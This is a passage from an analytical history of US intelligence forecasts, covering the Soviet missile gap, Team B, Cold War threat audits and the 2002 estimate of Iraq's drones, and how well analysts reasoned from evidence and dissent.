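| September 1961 | Present force | 10–25 | No dissent | About 50 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | No dissent | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 (CIA) | 200 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | No dissent | About 250 | 91 |

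Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation in those years, made the figure of four famous in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), but the September 1961 estimate gives a range of 10 to 25. The low end allowed for launchers at the Tyuratam test range and one operational complex, perhaps at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The high end allowed for a few complexes that the satellites had missed. Four is a count made with hindsight, which Parkinson and Potter take from a reconstruction of the whole Soviet program later in the 1960s. They note that analysts did not firmly identify Plesetsk as a site for the first type of Soviet ICBM until 1962. Nobody could have justified a number as exact as four in September 1961. Both figures count launchers, and the Soviets probably had more missiles than that, because CIA analysts believed each launcher could fire again after some hours.

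The error arose mainly because the first Soviet ICBM flew well but was a poor weapon. It was huge and could not stay fueled for long. Soviet leaders apparently decided around 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. American analysts saw the tests continue and assumed that large-scale deployment would follow.

### Did the Army and Navy reason better?

From 1960 on, the Air Force usually gave the highest estimate of Soviet missile numbers and the Army and Navy the lowest, in line with their budget interests. A large Soviet force would justify the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles. The Navy was developing Polaris, a missile that submarines could hide at sea, so its case for funding depended less on how many missiles the Soviets had. The Army competed with both for money. When the Air Force cited the Soviet missile threat in asking for 805 Minuteman ICBMs by the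 end of fiscal 1964, the Army recommended stopping at 400. Parkinson and Potter judge that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported "the short-term interests of the individual services."

But the Army and Navy also had the better argument, and a reader could have seen that in June 1961. They pointed out in the CIA estimate that the Soviet missile was about twice the size of the American Atlas, used fuel that was hard to handle, and depended on railways. Building launchers for it would be a big job that American intelligence should have noticed. The Soviets had built trial launch sites for other missiles at the test range before or while they built operational ones, but no such site for the ICBM had appeared until 1960. The year before the estimate, the Army had objected that colleagues were dismissing "negative indications" as insufficient evidence. Its underlying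 point was that failing to find something large in a careful search is evidence that it isn't there.

The Air Force started from Soviet intentions. Its intelligence chief argued that the Soviets sought world domination and needed clear military superiority to achieve it, and that their secrecy explained why so few missile sites had been found. He did have some physical evidence. He believed at least six areas showed reasonably good signs of deployment, and he was considering about 20 more. But he could have explained any failure to find missiles by saying the Soviets had hidden them well.

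Better reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Army and Navy were often badly wrong. In February 1960 they expected about 140 Soviet launchers in mid-1961, 35 times the later count and not far below the Air Force's 185. *Status of the Soviet ICBM Development Program* (Heires, 1958) gave the intelligence board a committee review in November 1958. In that review, the Army joined the Air Force and the CIA in saying that the Soviets could have about 500 ICBMs sometime in 1961, or at the latest in 1962. The Army's bomber forecast was probably too low, as one would expect from a service that liked low numbers. It expected 75 heavy bombers in mid-1963, and the Air Force's forecast of 200 now looks closer to the truth.

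Budget interests don't explain all the high estimates. The State Department had no missile programs to fund, yet in June 1961 its intelligence director put the probable Soviet force at 75 to 125 launchers, above the CIA's figure, and wanted the estimate to say it could be as large as 200. He argued that policymakers needed to know the largest force the evidence allowed. This may have been an honest preference for caution, like the one Richard Betts described, but it led him to almost the same number as the Air Force, which had a budget interest in a high estimate.

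On balance, each service's stake predicts the order of the forecasts fairly well from 1960 but is a poor guide to how far each was from the truth. The Army and Navy probably looked harder for flaws in the high estimates because a low one suited them, and by 1961 they had found real flaws. Their analysis was the best available, so discounting it because of their motive would have been a mistake. But trusting them simply because they disagreed with the Air Force would have misled a listener about bombers in 1963.

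### Hearings, photographs and secrecy

In January 1960 two Senate bodies, both chaired by Lyndon Johnson, held a joint closed hearing where senators including Symington questioned Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence. A week earlier, the new defense secretary, Thomas Gates, had said that there was no missile gap and that intelligence now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Johnson said the senators wanted to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed." Dulles replied that the new estimate also reflected new evidence. The senators' suspicion was understandable, since the administration wanted to hold down spending, but they were demanding an explanation for the lower number when the old one had rested on an arbitrary figure.

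The hearing's one useful effect was that Dulles came out of it angry and ordered a much larger effort to find deployed ICBMs. The CIA had been devoting the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts to the search, and he approved a task force of about 30. An interagency group also reviewed every suspected launch site. The Air Force had briefed the intelligence board from its own closely held list of sites without giving the committee its data, and the committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand the data from his own service. Parkinson and Potter report that the group examined about 95 locations and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. It rated only four of the others "possible" and none "probable".

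Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, the CIA officers who led the task force, also asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles. Inlow worked out that deploying 500 missiles on the forecast schedule could require up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. The U-2 had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so it might have missed the launchers, but analysts were much less likely to have missed every trace of an effort that size.

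The dispute led to a new U-2 flight on May 1, 1960, with Plesetsk and another suspected complex at Yur'ya among its main targets. Both had launch facilities that the photographs would have identified, but Soviet defenses shot the plane down, and the overflights ended. That August, a satellite from the secret CORONA program returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In spring 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax, though he added that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. His word alone did not settle the dispute, and the June estimate was still far too high. New satellite photographs taken in June and July 1961 settled it.

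Photographs ended belief in both gaps inside the government, but secrecy kept officials from using them to correct the public. When the CIA lowered its Bison figures in November 1956 without revealing the U-2 as its source, some members of Congress suspected that someone had either inflated the old numbers to help the Air Force or cut the new ones to save money. They could not tell an honest correction from a political one. Secrecy also constrained Eisenhower in the 1960 election campaign, when John Kennedy attacked his administration over the missile gap. A few days after the agencies issued the September 1961 estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, published its main conclusion in the *Washington Post*. The following month Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a public speech that the United States had the stronger nuclear force.

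By then Congress had approved about $1.3 billion in extra defense money, which Eisenhower had requested after Sputnik, in early 1958. For fiscal 1961 it provided more than $600 million above his request, though not all of that was for missiles. The United States built nearly 750 B-52s and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after the missile gap had vanished. In 1967 President Johnson told an audience that satellite photographs had shown how far off the guesses were, and that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

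### What the signals showed before the photographs

The Air Force stood to gain from both alarms, and Symington, Kennedy and Johnson all sought the Democratic nomination in 1960. These obvious interests were a reason to examine the claims more closely, but the same reason applied to the low estimates.

It was also partly possible to judge at the time whether the proposed remedies fit the threat, and the results were mixed. More B-52s were an odd response to Soviet bombers because they couldn't shoot them down, and the Air Force had wanted more B-52s anyway. The Air Force's best argument was that a larger force would be more likely to survive an attack and retaliate. But dispersing the existing bombers and keeping more of them on alert, as the Gaither panel recommended, did that more directly and cheaply. Those measures made sense even if the chance of a large Soviet missile force was modest,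 while the case for 600 American ICBMs depended far more on the forecast of such a force being right.

People with access to the secret estimates could see that almost no observed evidence supported the ICBM figures. Analysts had better evidence for the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In June 1961 they had reports of missiles, equipment and fuel shipments near the Soviet borders, and estimated that 250 to 300 medium-range missiles would soon be ready to launch. The September photographs left that number essentially unchanged, although they showed that the missiles stood at fixed sites and not, as analysts had thought, with mobile units. The ICBM estimate, which rested on inference, fell sharply. CIA (1961) had explained in an annex on method that its bomber figures by then rested on good information about production and units, while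 its missile figures rested much more on indirect evidence.

Expert dissent was plentiful by August 1960, and the Army's footnote about negative indications addressed the central issue. Agreement among the rival services was a less reliable guide. In 1957 even the Navy expected 400 heavy bombers, about three times the real number, and in 1958 the Army agreed with the Air Force about 500 missiles. The services' judgments were not usefully independent, because they all relied on the same few tests and started from the same arbitrary number. Even the lowest forecast in August 1960 was for 50 launchers the following summer.

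At least insiders could check the claims, and the predicted dates kept slipping. The agencies expected the first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, then at some time in 1959, then in the second half of 1959. They finally settled on January 1, 1960, "for planning purposes", though they had not found an operational site. But most of them lowered their forecasts when the tests came more slowly than expected, and the September 1961 forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 was right.

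The Air Force lowered its figures too, but they stayed well above the others. In June 1961 its intelligence chief argued that further failures to find missiles should not count against his estimate. He wrote that some of his suspected sites might prove mistaken, but "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them."

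## Soviet forces underestimated, then overestimated, 1962 to 1993

After the missile gap, American forecasts went from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. For about ten years, the Pentagon predicted fewer missiles and bombers than the Soviets later deployed. When critics noticed this in the mid-1970s, they pushed the estimates back up, and by the 1980s officials were again exaggerating what Soviet weapons could do.

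### Ten years of low forecasts

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, documented the low forecasts in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected 51 long-range forecasts, which the government had recently declassified, from the Secretary of Defense's annual posture statements to Congress for 1962 to 1972. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure for Soviet weapons at a future date. In 42 of the 51, the Soviets ended up with more weapons than the high figure.

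| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Actual number above the high figure | Middle of the forecast as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 9 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 12 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 12 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 9 | 77% |

The percentages for missiles make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the predicted launchers already existed or were under construction. Wohlstetter also excluded those launchers and found that the Soviets added about three times as many new ICBM launchers as the middle forecast, and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles.

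Wohlstetter thought embarrassment over the exaggerated missile gap had encouraged later underestimates of Soviet forces. Many American strategists also believed that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy a few enemy cities, and assumed Soviet leaders agreed. In 1965 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara saw "no indication" that the Soviets wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. When Soviet construction paused, perhaps because of bad weather or to prepare for a better missile, officials and newspapers reported that the program was leveling off.

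A CIA history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, finds that analysts in the 1960s underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as their predecessors had overestimated it. It adds that the 1960s estimates did not account for how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile forces.

McNamara had a stake in these forecasts too. He had settled on 1,000 American ICBMs and was resisting pressure for more weapons, a position that was easier to defend if the Soviet program was modest. The Air Force, which had been badly wrong about missiles in 1961, did better on at least one question in this period. Its intelligence staff often dissented from estimates that the Soviets would build no new medium bomber, and anyone who ignored the Air Force because of the missile gap would have missed the one they did build, the Backfire.

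Critics of Wohlstetter's comparison objected to his choice of data. It began just after the missile gap, so it left out the most famous overestimates, and it covered the number of weapons but not how well they worked. He also used posture statements, which are political documents, instead of the National Intelligence Estimates. Wohlstetter answered this last objection by noting that the Secretary's forecasts were precise and that the Secretary used them to justify actual programs. The Secretary had also said that his high figures were above the highest in the intelligence estimates which, if true, means those estimates were too low as well.

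The choice of years is a more serious problem. In 1980 Les Aspin, a congressman who later became Secretary of Defense, reviewed American forecasts and found both underestimates and overestimates. The 51 forecasts are also less evidence than they seem, because they came from about ten annual statements and one mistaken assumption could make several of them wrong. They still refute the claim Wohlstetter was attacking, that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces. Wohlstetter himself wrote that officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low, and sometimes got it right.

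He also questioned whether exaggerating a threat always leads to more spending. McNamara's main argument against a large missile defense was that the Soviets could overwhelm it, and a bigger Soviet force made that argument stronger. This resembles the case in Bendor and colleagues' model where Congress gives up on holding the road because the price is too high.

### A program that satellites could not count

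The Soviet biological weapons program was a more complete surprise. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards secretly expanded its work on them. Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products.

Western governments had some evidence. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviets blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on the case, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that found most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory during the day. In 1994 the team reported that the anthrax had come from the laboratory.

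Even the officials who suspected a leak did not know how large the program was. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the organization's real purpose. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and said that the program had employed tens of thousands of people. Alibek later worked in American biodefense, so he stood to benefit from alarm about the threat. But Pasechnik had described the program before he did, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, although the admission was not in Russia's interest.

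It is harder to say whether Western agencies worried less about the program than their evidence warranted. They had little evidence before 1979. A laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, and satellite photographs do not show the difference. In 1961 the Army reasoned that a failed search for ICBMs was evidence of their absence, and the same reasoning would have been badly wrong about this program.

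### Choosing Team B

Wohlstetter's article helped persuade the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers, scientists and public figures, that the intelligence agencies were still too relaxed. In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed that outside experts examine the agencies' secret data to see whether they reached different conclusions. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

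The agencies' own analysts became Team A. Three B teams examined Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives, but the name Team B usually means the last. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it.

Accounts differ on who chose the members. In *Team B*, a defense of the exercise, Pipes (1986) writes that Bush picked him on the advice of CIA staff, and that before joining he had never met anyone on the advisory board. He took two candidates from a CIA list and proposed others himself, and Bush approved most of them. They included Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which investigated the affair, found in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) that advisory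 board members took an active part in selecting the teams.

Team B's own report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organizers deliberately chose experts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

Team B's members saw Team A's data and could request more. They had at most twelve weeks, which they called clearly insufficient. They concluded that the agencies relied too much on what satellites and sensors could measure and too little on what Soviet officers wrote about war. This led analysts to "mirror-image", or assume that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. American strategists mostly saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts supposed that Soviet missiles existed only to deter an attack. Team B argued that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the Soviet threat might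 peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

As Calvert's model of biased advice implies, a somber report from experts chosen for their somber views proved little by itself. The experts' specific arguments deserved more attention because other people could check them.

### Backfires and submarines

Team B made one easily checked forecast, which was that the Soviets would build the Backfire bomber in large numbers, with "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984." *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* (Cahn, 1993) reports that they had 235 in 1984. Anne Cahn, a former arms-control official under President Carter, was hardly neutral, but the difference is too large to blame on her choice of figures. According to The Space Review, the Soviets built almost 500 Backfires over the whole program.

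At the end of 1976, Team B counted just over 20 Backfire bombers at operational bases. Reaching the forecast 500 by early 1984 would have taken about 65 new bombers a year, but the actual figures imply about 30. In 1979, during negotiations on the SALT II arms treaty, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised not to build more than 30 a year. Team B could not have foreseen that promise, which may have prevented an increase. But the Soviets said they were already building 30 a year, so production was well below the forecast rate even before the promise.

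The number mattered because Team B used it to argue about the bomber's purpose. The agencies disagreed about whether the Backfire was meant to attack the United States or closer targets, such as NATO bases and China. A recent CIA study had estimated its combat radius at about 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles, too short for most missions against America without refueling. Team B made a fair point about what the plane could do when it replied that Backfires had probes for refueling in flight, and that the United States counted its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber despite an even shorter range.

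Team B also set out the evidence against its view. The Soviets had few tankers, had practiced little refueling, flew Backfires on fairly short missions, and did not send them to Arctic bases. Team B then argued that 500 Backfires, together with a new shorter-range bomber, would seem too many for nearby targets alone. That forecast of 500, which turned out to be far too high, helped support a conclusion about Soviet intentions. In practice, the Soviets used their Backfires for medium-range bombing and attacks on ships.

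The argument about submarines was much harder to check. American missile submarines hid in the open ocean, and the agencies judged that the Soviets had little chance of learning to find them there within ten years. Team B thought this was far too confident and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Finding these submarines was among the Soviet Union's highest military priorities.
2. Soviet scientists had been working on the problem since the late 1950s, and from the mid-1960s they had put great effort into methods that did not depend on sound, such as detecting magnetic disturbances or a submarine's wake.
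3. After so much work, the lack of any deployed system was "difficult to understand".
4. Perhaps the Soviets had therefore already deployed one that American intelligence had not recognized.

The first two steps gave some reason to think that a secret system might exist, but failing to find one could not add to that reason. An unsuccessful search lowers the probability, though only a little if the search was poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10% chance of a secret system. If American intelligence had a 20% chance of noticing an existing system, an unsuccessful search would lower the chance that one existed to about 8%. If it had a 90% chance of noticing, the same failure would lower it to about 1%.

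Team B was right that a poor search is weak evidence of absence, but it mistakenly treated the missing system as a hint that the Soviets had one. By that reasoning, finding a system would have proved Team B right, but years of searching without finding one would not have proved it wrong. Team B also did not say what the device was, what its range was, or where the Soviets had put it. It added that Americans understood the technology poorly, so nobody could say what to look for. Its final position, that the probability of Soviet success was "not zero", would have been true of almost any weapon.

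A claim about a particular sensor would have been easier to test. The Navy could have tried a similar sensor against its own submarines, or checked whether Soviet ships and aircraft turned up near those submarines more often than chance would explain. Team B's request that neutral scientists review the evidence was sounder than its argument.

### The Senate's criticism and the defense

The Senate committee agreed that outside experts should review the estimates and that Team B had made some valid criticisms. But it judged that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome, and that the team had spent too much effort attacking old estimates instead of writing a new one. It also criticized the CIA for sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known professors, generals and former officials. Someone leaked the results to the press in what the committee called garbled and one-sided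 form. The two technical teams had worked better, with real discussion between the sides.

Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for political pressure on the estimates. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended it. He wrote that the aim had been to find out why earlier estimates had been wrong, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 might have chosen people who had doubted the missile gap. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had refused to decide which side was right about the Soviets. He thought it made no sense to judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate.

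Moynihan and Wallop had a good case. A one-sided panel of critics can be useful if everyone knows it is one-sided and somebody checks its claims. In this exercise, nobody was assigned to rule on the disagreements afterwards. A second panel, of people who thought the agencies were too alarmed, might also have helped, since the analysts faced criticism from only one side.

The two sides disagreed about whether Team B had changed the estimate. Pipes recalls in *Commentary* that in December 1976 Team A presented a revised draft that agreed with his team on every essential point. Howard Stoertz, who led Team A, replied in a letter to the magazine that the agencies had been growing more worried for several years because the Soviet buildup continued, and that they adopted some of the B teams' points but not their more extreme views. The Senate committee also rejected a press report that Team B had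 turned the estimate around.

Team B's defenders now argue mainly that it understood Soviet aims. An encyclopedia article titled *Team B* quotes one defender who concedes that the report contained mistakes but says that Russian sources prove it "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". The article also cites Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and CIA analyst, who found that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still praises the team for exposing mirror-imaging, which it says continues to distort American assessments.

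Team B's defenders are right that mirror-imaging was a problem. It had contributed to the low forecasts of the 1960s, and Soviet military writers did discuss how to win a nuclear war. But a country can plan to fight if deterrence fails without believing that it can win. Team B too readily inferred that belief from Soviet planning, and it sometimes misread the writings it relied on. Cahn points out that Team B translated the title of a famous Russian military treatise as the "science of conquest", when the words mean the science of winning, which every army studies.

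The claim about Soviet aims also became difficult to disprove. In January 1977, soon after newspapers reported on Team B, Brezhnev began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war. Stoertz later suggested that Soviet behavior since 1977 cast doubt on Pipes's view. Pipes answered that the publicity had taught Soviet leaders to stop boasting. He may have been right, but if so, neither boasts nor denials from Soviet leaders could be evidence against his view.

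Both teams may have neglected the possibility that Soviet programs were partly responses to American ones. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA collection of essays on the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union, observes that American analysts almost never considered this in their estimates, though Team B had complained that they considered it too much.

Its views spread anyway. Several members helped lead the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher defense spending, and by Pipes's count nearly thirty of President Reagan's early appointees belonged to the group. One of the group's main themes was a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when accurate Soviet missiles could supposedly destroy American ICBMs in their silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, concluded that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force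 and that the window never existed. The Senate committee had praised the B teams' work on missile accuracy, among other subjects, so a cooperative review did not guarantee a correct estimate.

### Soviet spending, revised downward

While the Reagan administration was arguing for its buildup, the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had been growing more slowly than it had thought. In 1983 it told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that inflation-adjusted spending had grown by about 2% a year since 1976, compared with 4% to 5% a year in the decade before. Spending on new weapons had hardly grown.

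The Soviet government published no believable military budget, so CIA analysts estimated one. They counted the weapons, troops and bases they could observe, estimated what each would cost, and added up the results. Either the counts or the prices could be wrong. In the mid-1970s the CIA raised its estimate of the military's share of the Soviet economy from 6–8% to 11–13%. Pipes cites this as one reason the advisory board lost confidence in the agency. But most of the increase came from new information about prices. Soviet factories were less efficient than analysts had thought, so the same weapons used up more of the economy. The revision meant that Soviet leaders gave the military a higher priority than analysts had believed, but it did not mean they had twice as many weapons.

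The 1983 revision took years because a lasting slowdown is hard to tell from a pause between generations of weapons. In the 1960s, officials had mistaken pauses for the end of the Soviet buildup. In the late 1970s, analysts saw production level off and expected it to rise again. Both mistakes were reasonable with only a year or two of data, so estimates need revising as more data arrives.

The DIA disagreed with the CIA and reported faster growth. It had an obvious stake, because the Defense Department, its parent, was asking for large increases. But it also had a serious argument. The CIA itself acknowledged that even flat spending at the Soviet level bought a great many missiles, tanks and aircraft each year, and a commander facing those weapons would care more about their number than about the rate of growth. Still, the revision mattered because officials had been using the growth rate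 as evidence that the danger was increasing.

The CIA's lower figure deserved extra weight because the agency's leadership had reason not to publish it. William Casey, the director, was a close ally of Reagan and shared his dark view of the Soviets, and the revision weakened the case for a policy they both supported. Congress could also see both agencies' figures and ask each to explain them. This was a better arrangement than the Team B exercise because the two agencies reported regularly and had to defend their earlier numbers.

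### The 1993 audit of the nuclear triad

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, made the most thorough check of the claims behind the buildup. In April 1990 the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked it to compare the main programs for modernizing the triad, the American nuclear force of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. In September 1992 GAO issued eight classified reports, and Eleanor Chelimsky, who directed the work, sent the committee an *Unclassified Summary Statement on the GAO Triad Project* (1992). She described the results to a Senate committee in June 1993, in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad* (1993).

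Her staff found that the Pentagon had not made such a comparison for at least thirty years. They judged each weapon on seven measures, including accuracy, reliability and the chance of surviving an attack, using test and operational data wherever they could. They also calculated each system's cost over thirty years. Chelimsky explained in *Triad Hearing Follow-up* (1993) that the Pentagon typically counted only the cost of acquiring a weapon, while GAO also included the cost of keeping it in service.

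GAO found that officials had overstated the Soviet threat to all three parts of the triad. Between 1972 and 1991 the Soviets had fewer and less effective air defenses than the Pentagon had projected, and they never deployed the defenses that the B-2 stealth bomber was supposed to defeat. GAO also found no current or foreseeable technology that could reliably locate even one American missile submarine on patrol, yet officials had cited a possible breakthrough to justify expensive new bombers and land-based missiles as a hedge.

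The "window of vulnerability" depended on several doubtful assumptions. Its proponents used the highest estimates of the accuracy, power and reliability of Soviet missiles. They ignored the American submarines and bombers that would have survived to retaliate, and the warning systems that would have detected the attack. Each assumption might have been defensible as a precaution, but all of them together were much less likely to be true than any one alone.

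The audit also compared what people believed about American weapons with the evidence:

| Weapon | Common belief | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| B-1B bomber (new) | It was hard to see on radar | The Pentagon had published only the head-on measurement; those from the side and rear were much larger |
| Peacekeeper ICBM (new) | It was very accurate and reliable | Fewer than 25 test launches supported the accuracy figures, and the Pentagon withheld data on the warhead's reliability |
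| Advanced Cruise Missile (new) | It flew much farther than the missile it would replace | The older missile's range was better than reported, so the gain was slight |
| B-52 bomber (old) | It was wearing out | In 1990 its airframes were only about halfway through their expected lives |
| Missile submarines (old) | Orders reached them slowly and unreliably | Communications were about as fast and reliable as those to missile silos |

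Cahn, writing about the audit, quoted Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense for most of the buildup, who said in his defense, "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business." Caution could explain why officials exaggerated Soviet weapons and underrated the B-52, but not why they overrated the B-1B and the Peacekeeper, since a cautious planner would have worried that new American weapons might fail. The errors made the threat look larger, the old weapon worse and the proposed replacement better than the evidence supported, all of which helped to sell the replacement. The Navy's new D-5 submarine missile was an exception. In tests it roughly matched the best estimates of the Peacekeeper's accuracy and reliability, though many people believed that submarine missiles could not destroy the hardest targets.

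The Pentagon partly agreed with some findings and rejected others. On Soviet air defenses, it replied that old projections always differ from later information. Chelimsky answered that ordinary mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates, but the Pentagon's projections were rarely too low and in the vast majority of cases "greatly overstated" the threat.

Her answer rules out random error but not honest error, because a shared assumption can bias a whole series of estimates without anyone intending to mislead. Wohlstetter's forecasts had also nearly all missed in one direction, and they made the threat look smaller. The stronger evidence of salesmanship is that the errors about American weapons corresponded to those about Soviet weapons.

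The Bush administration had already made several cuts that matched GAO's early drafts. It reduced the planned B-2 force from 75 to 20, canceled a small mobile ICBM and a plan to carry Peacekeepers on trains, and nearly halved its order for the new cruise missile. The audit may have contributed, but the Soviet Union had also collapsed, which would have been reason enough. Congress had asked for the comparison only in 1990, after paying for most of the buildup. By the time Chelimsky testified, five more B-2s were among the main purchases still in question, and she told the senators there was no strategic reason to buy them.

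## Iraq's drones and the reform of intelligence, 2002 to 2015

In October 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war with Iraq, American intelligence agencies warned that Saddam Hussein was probably developing a drone to spread biological agents, and that it could threaten the United States. Air Force intelligence, which had been the most alarmed agency during the missile gap forty years earlier, was the only one to object formally. After the invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had built its drones for reconnaissance and electronic warfare.

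### The evidence for the warning

The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) listed a new unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) among Iraq's weapons programs and said it was "probably" meant to spread biological agents. The claim appeared in the key judgments, a summary at the front. US intelligence agencies wrote this National Intelligence Estimate in three weeks because several senators had asked for one. Such estimates normally take months.

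The analysts had arrived at "probably" mainly by reasoning from Iraq's past. The 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel on the intelligence failure, reconstructs the steps. Iraq later admitted that before the 1991 Gulf War it had tried to turn a MiG-21 fighter into a pilotless aircraft that would spray biological agents. In the mid-1990s it began converting the L-29, a jet trainer, and analysts judged that the L-29 had taken over the MiG's mission. When an L-29 crashed in 2000 and the tests stopped, they judged that Iraq's new small drones had taken over the mission.

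Each step was plausible, but the conclusion was less likely to be true than any single step. Suppose, with invented numbers, there was a 70% chance that the L-29 took over the mission and, if it did, a 70% chance that the small drones later took it over from the L-29. The chance that both happened is then 49%.

There was very little direct evidence that the drones were meant for biological weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes more than twenty intelligence reports on the small drones, none of which suggested that they were probably meant for biological agents. At least eleven reports gave other missions for the small drones or the L-29s, including attacks on ships, reconnaissance and air defense training. The estimate's summary was more confident than its chapter on biological weapons,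 in which the analysts admitted having "no information linking the current UAV development with BW [biological warfare] delivery".

Analysts also had a way to dismiss contrary evidence. According to the WMD Commission, a memorandum for senior officials predicted that Iraq would probably say the drones were for reconnaissance or target practice. That explanation would then seem like a cover story even if it were true.

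### The mapping software

The only evidence that Iraq intended to use drones against the United States was an order for mapping software. An Iraqi general had sent a shopping list, including autopilots and gyroscopes, to a procurement agent living abroad. In 2001 the agent asked a distributor for prices, and the quote for the autopilot package included Garmin maps of the fifty American states. The agent included them in his final order in early 2002. The distributor became suspicious and told its country's authorities. Because the maps were useless outside the United States, the agencies wrote that the order "strongly suggests" that Iraq was looking into drone missions against American targets.

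When a foreign intelligence service questioned the agent, he said that he had not understood everything in the package, that the maps were cheap, and that he had worried the other parts might not work without them. A CIA analyst saw on the distributor's website that the maps were not on the same page as the autopilots, and concluded that the agent was lying. The analyst later found that the 2001 version of the site had offered the maps just as the agent described.

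By the time senior officials met to approve the estimate, several CIA analysts wanted to tone down "strongly suggests". George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, did not learn of their concerns until after the meeting. He kept the wording because the agencies had already agreed on it and nobody had confirmed the new information. The CIA did not send the other agencies a report on these doubts until November 18, more than a month after Congress voted.

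### The Air Force dissent

The Air Force's intelligence director disagreed that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons. He wrote that the new drone's small size suggested it was meant for reconnaissance, although it could in principle carry such weapons. His dissent was easy to find in the classified estimate, among the key judgments and just below the claim about mapping software.

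The Air Force operated most of the American military's drones, and its intelligence branch was primarily responsible for the technical analysis of foreign ones. Bob Boyd, who directed the Air Force Intelligence Analysis Agency, explained the Air Force's reasoning in CBS News' *Iraqi Drones Not For WMD*, an Associated Press report from 2003. He said the drones appeared too small to carry much more than a camera and a video recorder. Iraq's drone program and its suspected biological program had separate sites and staff. Iraq's order for mapping software proved little, because such software often came bundled with maps. Boyd also said that his analysts relied more on satellites and less on defectors than other agencies did.

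The Senate Intelligence Committee found that most analysts thought the drones' main missions were conventional, although only the Air Force dissented in a footnote. Analysts at the Pentagon's DIA agreed with the Air Force about the small drones, but saw no need to join the dissent because the main text never said the drones were primarily for biological weapons. The State Department's drone analyst also agreed, and said he had not joined because the schedule was rushed. The CIA told the committee that it had believed most Iraqi drones were for reconnaissance or target practice, but had left those uses out because the estimate was about weapons of mass destruction. Each omission is understandable, but together they left readers with a judgment that most of the specialists did not hold.

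No large Air Force weapons program depended on what Iraq's drones were for, and a threat to American cities might even have helped the service ask for air defense money. Its dissent was therefore slightly against its interest, if it had one. It may still have been biased, because it used most of its own drones for reconnaissance and could easily have assumed that Iraq did the same. Team B had criticized this kind of mirror-imaging, but here comparing Iraq with the United States gave the right answer.

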